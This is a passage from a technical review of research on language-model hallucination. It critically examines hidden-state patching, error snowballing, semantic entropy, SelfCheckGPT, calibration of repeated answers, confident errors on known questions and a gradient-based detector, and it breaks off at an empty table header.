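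However, the prompt had already determined how likely a hallucination was. Akarlar trained a linear model to predict each prompt's hallucination rate from the hidden state at its last token, before any sampling. On prompts not used in training, the predictions from layer 15 had a correlation of 0.776 with the actual rates. Some relationship had to exist, because the hidden states determine the output probabilities. But the predictor seems mainly to have separated risky types of prompt from safe ones, and there is little sign that it could identify the risky prompts within a type. The correlation was −0.05 among prompts about made-up entities and −0.20 among those with false premises. It was 0.45 among the 14 factual prompts, which could be chance (p = 0.066).

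### Does the patching result need an attractor?

Akarlar then patched hidden states between correct and false runs of the same prompt, one layer at a time, just after the first token. Each single-layer test used eight prompts with three trials each. The table shows the best layer in each direction, followed by the controls.

| Intervention | Outcome | 95% interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| State from a false run into a correct run (layer 20) | 87.5% became false | 69.0–95.7% | 24 |
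| State from a correct run into a false run (layer 24) | 33.3% became correct | 17.9–53.3% | 24 |
| Correct state from a different prompt into a false run | 12.5% became correct | 5.9–24.7% | 48 |
| State from another false run into a false run | 12.5% became correct | 4.3–31.0% | 24 |
| No patch, fresh sample | 10.4% were correct | 4.5–22.2% | 48 |

Akarlar concludes that hallucination behaves like an attractor, a region of hidden-state space that is easy to enter and hard to leave. A simpler explanation is that wrong answers were already more common than right ones. If only 10.4 percent of fresh samples were correct, the other 89.6 percent were wrong or unclassifiable. If a patch merely disrupts a run, which then ends like any fresh sample, most disrupted correct runs would become false and few disrupted false runs would become correct, even without an attractor.

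The averages over all 28 layers are similar, with 68.5 percent of correct runs becoming false and 16.0 percent of false runs becoming correct. Akarlar compares the corruption rate with the 10.4 percent baseline, but that baseline counts correct answers, so it's only suitable for judging corrections. The experiment also needed a control to measure how often a correct run becomes false when patched with a state from a different correct run.

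The baseline is also surprisingly low, given that 32 percent of completions for the 27 mixed prompts were correct in the original 20 samples per prompt. Even the eight mixed prompts with the fewest correct completions averaged 16 percent correct. If the true baseline was near 32 percent, the best patch did no better than resampling would have.

Choosing the best of 28 layers also makes the results look stronger. A binomial calculation shows that if every layer had the same average rate, chance alone would produce a best layer at least this good more than half the time, for both corruption and correction. The results also changed when Akarlar repeated the layer 20 test. The corruption rate was 87.5 percent in one series and 58.3 percent in another. The correction rate was 20.8, 29.2 and 12.5 percent in three series. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory and recommends at least 100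 trials per test.

Akarlar also argues for an attractor because longer interventions worked better. Patching four steps in a row at layer 20 corrected 8 of 24 false runs (33.3 percent), compared with 3 of 24 (12.5 percent) for a single step. But these samples are small, and the same single-step patch had succeeded seven times in another series.

A false run might also be hard to correct because a patch changes a hidden state but not the text. If the run has already produced "Yangon", that word is part of the input at every later step, and the most natural continuation is a sentence about Yangon.

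### How an early error affects the rest of the answer

Researchers use the term snowballing for cases where a model makes an early mistake and then generates fluent justifications for it, even though the same model could identify the claim as false in isolation. Muru Zhang and colleagues described this effect in 2024, and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, credits them with the term.

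Chakrabarti looked for snowballing in long answers from the Qwen3 family of open models. A Claude model with web search marked each claim as supported or unsupported. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 29 percent of claims were unsupported when the previous claim was supported and 50 percent when it was not, a ratio of 1.71. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the figures were 74 and 80 percent, a ratio of 1.08. These figures include only answers with both kinds of claim, to exclude topics on which the model got everything wrong or everything right.

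Snowballing doesn't require random sampling. Under greedy decoding, on a smaller set of 32 prompts, the ratio ranged from 1.43 to 2.14 across the five model sizes tested. A wrong token in the text affects later tokens the same way whether the software drew it at random or chose it as the most probable.

But these ratios don't prove that one error causes the next. A model might have learned an actor's films but nothing about the actor's childhood, in which case the errors would cluster in the sentences about childhood. Models may also start with the facts they have learned best. Ivgi and colleagues found that Pythia-12B's lists almost always began with true items, continued with false ones and ended in repetition, even under greedy decoding. This could help explain why Chakrabarti finds more errors towards the end of an answer. On one benchmark, Qwen3-32B's error rate rose from 11 percent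 at the start to roughly 28 percent at the end, while Qwen3-0.6B's rose from 63 to roughly 72 percent. The larger model's error rate rose faster but remained far lower throughout.

To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti altered the model's probabilities after an error had begun. A larger model from the same family served as a reference. For each possible next token x, Chakrabarti compared the two models' probabilities:

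δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

Here p_M is the model's probability and p_O is the reference model's. A large positive δ means that the model considers the token much more likely than the reference does. Chakrabarti then replaced p_M with a new distribution:

q(x) ∝ p_M(x) exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

The number μ is the average of δ under the model's own probabilities. The squared term makes tokens less likely the further their δ is from that average, and λ sets the strength of this effect. The intervention narrowed the spread of disagreement, and Chakrabarti chose ν to keep the average the same.

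The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 percent with the best setting for each of six models. Chakrabarti prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second errors by intervening only between one unsupported claim and the next claim. These large effects show that many later errors were avoidable after the first one. However, the formula suppresses tokens to which the reference model assigns much lower probability, and many of those tokens are presumably false. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge, not from preventing the first error from causing later ones.

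An earlier error may also matter less if the prompt contains the relevant facts. Luo and colleagues tested models in conversations where the previous replies were either accurate reference texts or the model's own. Most models hallucinated slightly less often after their own replies, even though some of those replies contained errors. Llama-2-70B hallucinated in 8.5 percent of turns after its own replies and 9.8 percent after the reference texts. The prompts included background facts for the replies, which may have kept earlier errors from spreading.

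Chakrabarti's measurements also show that a model can be highly uncertain at the start of an unsupported claim and then predict the rest of it with much less uncertainty. For the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, the average next-token entropy was 0.57 nats just before the first unsupported claim, jumped to 1.39 nats at the start of the claim, and then settled at about 0.63.

The Myanmar prompt shows how an error can depend on both sampling and the hidden state. Before the model generated the first token, the hidden state gave most of the probability to wrong answers such as Yangon and a smaller share to Naypyidaw. Sampling determined which city appeared in each run, and the rest of the text followed from that choice. Without sampling, the model would probably have given a wrong answer every time. Sampling made the answers differ between runs, but Yangon was a likely answer because of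 the model's weights.

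## Measuring uncertainty by comparing sampled answers

The best evidence for the uncertainty account comes from asking a model the same question many times and checking whether the answers agree. These experiments are based on the hypothesis that hallucinations are diverse, which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) stated in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. At a temperature of 1, a model should give the same answer repeatedly if it knows the answer and varied answers if it doesn't.

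Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated the entropy of the exact wording. For a model with 52 billion parameters, entropy was lower on average for trivia questions that the model got right at temperature 0 than for those it got wrong. On programming problems, however, entropy became a worse indicator of correctness as models grew. Larger models solved harder problems, and they often wrote several different programs that all worked. The researchers warned that answer entropy is not a robust measure of what a model knows, especially for larger models.

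Grouping answers by meaning removes differences in wording, but it doesn't help when a question has several right answers, such as the paper's prompt "Name a celebrated civil rights leader". Long reasoning causes a similar problem. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that a small Qwen3 model's correct solutions to hard competition mathematics problems did not necessarily have low token entropy.

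### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to keep differences in wording from counting as uncertainty. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, but the first two answers now have the same meaning, with a total probability of 0.9, so the entropy over meanings is 0.33.

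Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method further in a paper in *Nature*. It has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, usually ten at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. A second language model judges entailment, comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group.
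3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c), where c runs over the groups.

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use the average log-probability per token. If a developer doesn't reveal probabilities, the discrete version of the method uses each group's share of the samples instead and performs about as well.

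If ten answers to the question about Australia's capital split 6–3–1, the discrete version of the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 0.90 nats |
| 6 Sydney, 3 Canberra, 1 Melbourne | 0.90 nats |
| 10 Sydney | 0 |
| 10 different cities | 2.30 nats |

A detector with a threshold of 0.5 nats would flag both of the first two rows, although the most common answer is right in one and wrong in the other. It would classify the ten identical wrong answers as reliable.

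The grouping step also makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 judgments by hand and found 92.7 percent correct on one dataset and 95.5 percent on another. Requiring entailment in both directions can be too strict. For example, "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but not the reverse. When a model gave both answers, the method therefore treated the model as uncertain and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

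### How well it detects wrong answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested an OPT model with 30 billion parameters, sampling ten answers per question. On TriviaQA, the answers had 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the distinct meanings reached 0.79.

The difference was smaller on CoQA, where the model reads a passage before answering. The ten sampled answers had an average of 1.77 distinct meanings when the model was wrong and 1.27 when it was right, and the AUROC was 0.77. Each set of answers has at least one meaning, so an average of 1.77 implies that all ten answers agreed on at least 23 percent of the questions the model got wrong. Some of those answers may have been correct but mislabeled, because the study judged correctness by word overlap.

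Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and simple arithmetic problems. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
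| P(True): the model sees its own sampled answers and judges whether one is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wording | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

The method also worked on longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, from which the researchers extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers then computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. Semantic entropy detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

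Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is meant to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong, falsehoods told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. Their AUROC scores still count every wrong answer, so the scores understate how well the method detects confabulations.

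They argue that confabulations must be a principal category of error, because a classifier trained on hidden states could in principle catch other kinds too and still did worse than comparing sampled answers. This is weak evidence, because the classifier was a simple logistic regression on one hidden state, with 400 training questions per dataset, and a better one might have done better. The researchers also withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, partly to induce confabulations. That probably raised the share of questions the models could only guess at, so the results don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

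### Token probabilities and SelfCheckGPT

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to look at the probabilities of the tokens in a single answer. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates why this might work. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model can give "footballer" a high probability, but after "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions, and whichever one it picks is likely to be false.

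Their own method, SelfCheckGPT, compares an answer with other sampled answers instead. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and human annotators found errors in 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences. They then sampled 20 more passages on each subject. In the best-performing version, they asked ChatGPT whether each sample supported each original sentence. A sentence's score is the share of "no" answers, with unclear replies counting as half.

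The first column of results below is the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores 73 because 73 percent of the sentences contain errors. The second is the correlation with human ratings of whole passages.

| Method | Finding wrong sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | – |
| Average token entropy | 80.7 | 0.56 |
| Average token log-probability | 83.2 | 0.57 |
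| Least probable token | 87.5 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 92.5 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT with ChatGPT | 93.4 | 0.78 |

Token probabilities therefore help detect hallucinations, but comparing samples works better. The entropy score was at a disadvantage because GPT-3's interface showed only the five most probable tokens. ChatGPT may also have relied on information from its training when it assessed the sentences, although the entailment model did almost as well.

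GPT-3's own samples were nearly as useful as a reference text. ChatGPT scored 93.4 when it compared the sentences with the samples and 93.6 when it compared them with the opening paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article. The gap was wider on the harder task of finding completely false sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, where ChatGPT scored 53 with the samples and 65 with the Wikipedia text. Random guessing would score 30. The samples may have done worse because they sometimes repeated the same falsehood.

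### How often a repeated answer is right

These detectors rank answers by risk, but they don't show whether an answer the model gives 80 percent of the time is right 80 percent of the time. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) found that token probability and how often an answer recurred across samples were both fairly well calibrated on unambiguous questions, and sampling helped more when questions were ambiguous.

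Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test at OpenAI, reported in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Their benchmark, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short questions with a single correct answer, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. They asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, took the most frequent answer, and compared its frequency with its accuracy.

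The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely the answer was to be correct. This held for every model, and for o1-preview, the best calibrated, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal. The uncertainty account would predict this, and the result is impressive given that o1-preview got only 43 percent of the benchmark's questions right and 48 percent wrong. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it. How often a model repeats an answer can be a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence it states.

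The test may have made the models look less overconfident than they are, because Wei and colleagues grouped answers by matching text. "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" would count as different answers, so the measured frequency of that date would be too low.

Frequency also depends on the temperature, so a match between frequency and accuracy at a temperature of 1 need not hold at other settings.

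### The number of samples and the temperature

Ten samples are often too few to measure semantic entropy accurately. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over ten birth dates for the surveyor. The true entropy is 2.30 nats, but ten samples will contain only about 6.5 different dates on average, and the discrete method's estimate will average 1.77 nats. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) shows the same effect for programs written by GPT-4o, grouped by what they do. Their measured entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with 30, and grew much more slowly after that.

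McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrowed a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If n samples contain k meanings, and f₁ of those appear only once, the estimated number of meanings is

kn / (n − f₁)

For the 6–3–1 split, this gives 30/9, or about 3.3 meanings instead of 3. If most meanings appear only once, the estimate is much higher than the observed count. McCabe and colleagues combined this formula with a second estimator, based on how similar the answers are, and used the result to correct the entropy. On biomedical questions, the correction cut the mean squared error of ten-sample estimates by 52 to 64 percent, depending on the model. The estimated number of meanings was also a good detector of wrong answers on its own.

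A more accurate entropy estimate may not detect wrong answers better, because AUROC depends only on how the estimates rank the answers. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) estimates the total probability of all unseen meanings and uses it to correct the entropy. Its estimator had consistently low error on simulated data, but its variant for detecting wrong answers ranked third among the methods compared.

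Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, aimed to reduce the number of samples needed. Their method starts with a prior estimate of how many different meanings the answers to a question are likely to have, and updates it after each sample. It also uses the fact that a meaning must be at least as probable as the sampled answers that express it. If one sampled answer has a probability of 0.95, the entropy must be low, and further samples would add little. The method keeps sampling only while its estimate is too uncertain, so harder questions get more samples.

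On average, it needed 59 percent as many samples as the original method to reach the same AUROC. The benefit is largest with few samples. With two samples per trivia question, its AUROC for a Llama 2 model was 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the discrete method. With five samples, it was 0.76, compared with 0.73. For a larger Mistral model, the two methods performed about equally at five samples. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes that another way to avoid the computation of repeated sampling is to train a probe that estimates semantic entropy from hidden states.

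Researchers disagree about the best temperature for this purpose, since low temperatures hide alternative answers and high ones add errors. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) reports that semantic entropy's detection score rose from 0.55 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.77 at 1.4. For models that answer questions about images, *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) found that temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 worked best and that gains levelled off at about 15 samples. *HACK* (2025) found that lowering the temperature of Mistral models from 1 to 0.5 left even more hallucinations with low semantic entropy.

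Pawar and colleagues trained classifiers on both token probabilities and semantic features, and found that the best temperature depends on the type of question. On ambiguous trivia questions, the classifiers' average AUROC fell from 0.70 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.46 at 1.2, which is worse than guessing. On questions that require combining several facts, it rose from 0.63 to 0.71 over the same range.

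Their results for newer models are much worse than those in *Nature*. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 on the seven datasets. One possible reason is that models trained to follow instructions may give answers that vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain, as *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes. They also grouped answers by overall similarity, which may partly explain the worse results because it can miss a single wrong figure that an entailment test should catch.

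A variant that uses degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups raised the AUROC on financial summaries from 0.49 to 0.75 for GPT-5.4, but scored only 0.47 with GPT-4.1-mini. Classifiers that combined token and semantic signals for every question were the most dependable, leading or tying in 11 of 26 comparisons, but they need labelled examples from the task they are used for.

### Did the random draw cause these errors?

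Semantic entropy detects many wrong answers, so the model's distribution over answers must be spread out for many errors. The answers that these studies graded as right or wrong were generated with little or no randomness, so the detectors' success doesn't show that random sampling causes those errors, even though the detectors work by sampling.

Manakul and colleagues generated their original GPT-3 passages at temperature 0, using a search for the most probable text. They used the 20 random samples only for comparison. Of the sentences in the original passages, 73 percent contained errors. Random sampling can't have caused these errors, but disagreement among the samples revealed most of them.

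Farquhar and colleagues likewise sampled at a temperature of 1 to measure entropy but judged a separate answer generated at 0.1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the tenth power. If the leading token has a probability of 0.7 at T = 1 and the runner-up 0.2, the ratio goes from 3.5 to about 276,000. Random sampling therefore almost never changes which token is chosen unless two tokens are nearly tied.

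The uncertainty also exists before the software samples a token. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out that services such as OpenAI's usually calculate the token probabilities they report from the unscaled logits, whatever the sampling temperature. Ciosek and colleagues found that their estimator was often competitive even with a single sampled answer and no others to compare it with, because that answer's probability already indicates how spread out the distribution is.

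A more plausible explanation is that missing knowledge causes both the uncertainty and the error, as with the surveyor's birth date. Farquhar and colleagues likewise describe the errors they detect as "caused by a lack of LLM knowledge". In the sotorasib example, as with the capital of Myanmar, random sampling still determines which answer appears in a given run.

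## Wrong answers given with high confidence

Semantic entropy can't flag a wrong answer that a model gives every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* reports a pilot test in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered each question ten times. The questions came from SQuAD, a dataset about Wikipedia articles. For about 12 percent of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical.

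The model may not have been certain in all of these cases. A wrong answer with a probability of 80 percent will appear ten times in a row about 11 percent of the time, and one with a probability of 90 percent about 35 percent of the time. On the other hand, requiring identical text excludes cases where the model gives the same wrong name in differently worded sentences.

The researchers then trained models on several differently worded versions of each correct answer, hoping that more varied output would expose guesses. They set the entropy threshold so that 80 percent of correct answers passed. On SQuAD, the share of hallucinations that also passed fell from 30.3 percent before the training to 22.4 percent after it. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, it fell from 33.7 to 19.0 percent. Accuracy on both datasets changed by less than three percentage points. Some of the repeated errors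 were probably guesses whose alternatives rarely appeared in ordinary sampling. But the training also changed the models' weights, so it may have created some of the disagreement between sampled answers.

### Errors on questions a model can answer

A model may repeat a falsehood because it never learned the truth. *HACK* concentrates on a more surprising case, in which a model gets a question wrong after answering it correctly under a different prompt. Its framework sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether it is certain of its answer:

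| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The researchers gave three small open models about 24,000 questions from TriviaQA and 23,000 from Natural Questions, with three worked examples in each prompt. The models answered each question six times, once under greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers counted a model as knowing the answer if all six responses matched the reference, and as not knowing it if none did. The models got about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and one third of the Natural Questions right every time. Only 3 to 5 percent of questions produced a mix of right and wrong answers, so random sampling at this temperature seldom decided whether an answer was right. The researchers excluded these mixed cases.

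They then changed the text in front of the known questions, but not the questions themselves. Some prompts demanded accuracy, and others imitated a persona, such as a nervous grandmother. One described two students, Alice and Bob, who needed only 50 percent to pass a test, and included deliberate spelling mistakes. The most realistic were ordinary requests for help. Under these prompts, the models gave wrong answers to roughly 4 to 6 percent of the TriviaQA questions and 7 to 14 percent of the Natural Questions that they had answered correctly before.

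Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but wrongly answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt began with an instruction to be truthful and accurate. The model used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the error.

The added sentences may not explain all of it either, because the new prompts contained one worked example instead of three, and examples affect the results of the knowledge test. When the researchers repeated that test without any examples, the results agreed with those of the other versions only about 80 percent of the time.

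### How certain the wrong answers were

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *HACK*, calls confident errors on known questions CHOKE, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". It used two prompts, the story of Alice and Bob and a child's request for help with a school project, and found that between 10 and 40 percent of the errors on known questions counted as certain. *HACK* used 56 realistic prompts in seven groups and found a range of 9 to 43 percent.

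Both papers measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. The table gives the share of errors on known questions that counted as certain for Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version.

| Measure | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Natural Questions | Mistral-Instruct, TriviaQA | Mistral-Instruct, Natural Questions |
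|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 42.1% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |

The first two measures can be misleading. When asked for a solid figure with five flat faces, Gemma-2-9B answered "pentagon" under one prompt and the correct answer, "pentahedron", under another. If both words begin with the same token, a high probability for that token doesn't show that the model was certain of "pentagon". Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it compares whole answers.

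The shares also depend on the threshold. The researchers took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the threshold that minimised the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. Suppose there are 100 of each:

| Threshold | Wrong answers above | Right answers below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45 | 12 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 55 | 63 |

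This method sets the threshold at 0.5, which classes 20 percent of the errors as certain. The same answers would give 45 percent at a threshold of 0.3 and 8 percent at 0.8. With 2,000 right answers in the same proportions, the method would set the threshold at 0.3. The researchers saw the same effect in their data and used equal numbers of right and wrong answers because this produced a stricter threshold.

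In one of Simhi and colleagues' tests of Mistral, an answer counted as certain if its probability exceeded 0.5, and about 20 percent of the errors did. This threshold is quite weak, since even a perfectly calibrated model would get nearly half of its answers wrong at a probability just above 0.5. The result for Mistral-Instruct is much stronger, because about 20 percent of its errors had a probability of at least 0.9. This difference suggests that post-training plays a role. In their one comparison of model sizes, Gemma-2-27B made its errors with at least as much certainty as the smaller Gemma-2-9B.

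Some questions tend to produce confident errors even when the prompt changes. For Mistral on Natural Questions, *HACK* measures confidence by first-token probability and compares the confident errors under pairs of different prompts. On average, 40.6 percent of the questions in either set appeared in both, compared with 13.6 percent for randomly chosen errors. More than half of the questions still produced a confident error under only one of the two prompts.

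### How much of the total they make up

A supporter of the uncertainty account can correctly reply that confident errors are a minority and that their share depends on the threshold. Even in experiments designed to find them, at least 57 percent of the errors on known questions fell on the uncertain side of the threshold.

High-confidence errors are much rarer as a share of all wrong answers. Mistral got about 5 percent of its 15,493 known TriviaQA questions wrong under the realistic prompts, which is roughly 765 errors. It never answered another 7,650 questions correctly. If 17.6 percent of the 765 errors were made with high certainty, that makes about 135, or 1.6 percent of all these wrong answers. The same calculation for Natural Questions gives 1.7 percent. These are rough estimates because the researchers measured certainty on a somewhat different set of prompts and questions.

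However, nobody measured how many of the 7,650 other errors were confident, so the true share of confident errors could be far higher than 2 percent. For example, a model that has learned to name Sydney as Australia's capital will fail all six attempts and will be classified as lacking the knowledge. Simhi and colleagues left such errors to future work.

### The steering check

Six wrong answers don't prove that a model lacks a fact, so the researchers behind *HACK* checked their classification by steering. They averaged the internal vectors for correct answers (F) and for hallucinations (H) in 48 attention heads, then added the difference to each new vector E:

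E′ = E + α(F − H)

The researchers set α, which controls the strength of the push, to 5. Steering adds no outside facts, so they reasoned that it could correct an answer only if the model already had the right one. The paper reports that steering corrected up to 22 percent of the errors on known questions but less than 8 percent of the other errors. It also turned at most 7 percent of correct answers into wrong ones.

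The difference supports the classification, but it wasn't always large. For Gemma on Natural Questions with the story of Alice and Bob, steering corrected 7.3 percent of the errors on known questions and 4.9 percent of the others. A simpler explanation is also possible. If a model answers a question correctly under a slightly different prompt, then when it gets the question wrong, the right answer is probably almost as likely as the one it gives, and steering in almost any direction might change the answer. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test this.

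### Asking the same question hundreds of times

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) classifies all wrong answers, including those to questions that a model never gets right. It uses "hallucination" only for wrong answers that express no doubt. "Confident" here describes an answer's wording, not its probability.

Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text and found that only 35 percent defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The papers all had "hallucination" in the title and were published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. The team also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on hallucination papers. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

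When a model gets a question wrong, Kim and colleagues ask it again in 30 paraphrases that add no hints. They combine these with several instructions and five decoding settings: greedy decoding, and temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7, each with a top_p of 0.8 or 0.95. With three instructions, this gives 450 combinations. The question then receives one of three labels:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one answer is correct.
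- **Expressed uncertainty:** no answer is correct, but at least one admits doubt.
- **Confabulation:** no answer is correct and none admits doubt.

The first name comes from psychology. People often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah's ark. "Confabulation" here means almost the opposite of what it means in Farquhar and colleagues' paper in *Nature*.

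Neither kind of hallucination is the same as a repeatable error. A model that gave hundreds of different birth dates for the surveyor, all wrong, would count as confabulating. A semantic illusion needs only one correct answer, which could be a lucky guess. With a 1 percent chance of success on each of 450 independent attempts, a model would be right at least once 99 percent of the time. But most of the semantic illusions look less like luck, because in half of them Llama 3.1 8B answered at least 13 percent of the paraphrases correctly, and Gemma 3 12B at least 17 percent.

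The labels are fairly stable. About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as all 30 (kappa of about 0.8). At a temperature of 0.7, Llama's answers had identical wording only 34 percent of the time, but the labels agreed 85 percent of the time. Sampling changed the wording much more often than the type of error. Adding paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit.

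Inviting the model to answer "I don't know" if uncertain had a much larger effect. The table shows the labels before and after the researchers added this instruction.

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Same, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Most of the confabulations were relabelled as expressed uncertainty. This favours the uncertainty account, because many errors that no rewording could correct were apparently guesses that the model had been told to present as answers. The change may look larger than it is, since one admission of doubt among hundreds of answers is enough for the new label. The researchers also chose the questions to cover all the labels, so the proportions don't show how common each type is in ordinary use.

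### Which detectors catch them

Kim and colleagues reran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of them detect errors by estimating uncertainty, and the table shows the average share of wrong answers that these seven missed.

| Instructions used for labelling | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
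| Same, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors were best at catching errors that the researchers don't count as hallucinations, those on questions where the model would admit doubt. Few confabulations remained once the model could say "I don't know", and the detectors missed half of these on average. The miss rate varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. It also ignores false alarms, so a detector that flagged nearly every answer would have a very low miss rate.

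Methods that estimated uncertainty from the model's words were the worst at catching confabulations, and methods that used its internal states were the best. The internal methods even caught confabulations more often than they caught semantic illusions. But there were only two verbal methods and four internal ones, and one method belonged to both groups.

*HACK* reports a similar pattern. A probe on the hidden states of layer 15 performed almost as well on confident errors as on other errors, while methods based on certainty did much worse. Some of that gap is expected, because the researchers selected the confident errors for high certainty.

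Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30 percent of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4 percent of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20 percent of the confabulations. One would expect this if the model lacked many of the relevant facts, although the low success rate suggests that the methods often failed to supply them.

### A gradient test for stubborn errors

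If a model repeats both its true and its false answers, a detector needs another way to tell them apart. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* proposes measuring how fragile an answer is. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the text it should produce. The researchers suggest that a fact learned from many contexts lies in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. A stubborn error, memorised from a few unusual examples, would lie in a narrow valley, where the same changes raise the loss sharply.

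Measuring this sharpness directly is too expensive for routine use, so they disturb the question instead:

1. The model answers the question, and a separate program picks out the main name in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan".
2. The researchers compute the gradient g, a vector that describes how the loss for that name would change with each weight in the last layer.
3. They add random noise to the vectors of the question's tokens and compute a second gradient, g′, for the same name.
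4. They calculate the score S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′)), where ‖g‖ is the length of the first gradient and the cosine is 1 if both point in the same direction.

If g has length 2 and the cosine is 0.95, the score is 0.1. If the noise turns the gradient enough to lower the cosine to 0.4, the score rises to 1.2 and the answer looks much more suspicious.

To test the method on errors that recur across samples, the researchers sampled five answers per question at a temperature of 1 and kept the questions whose answers largely agreed in meaning. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

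| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
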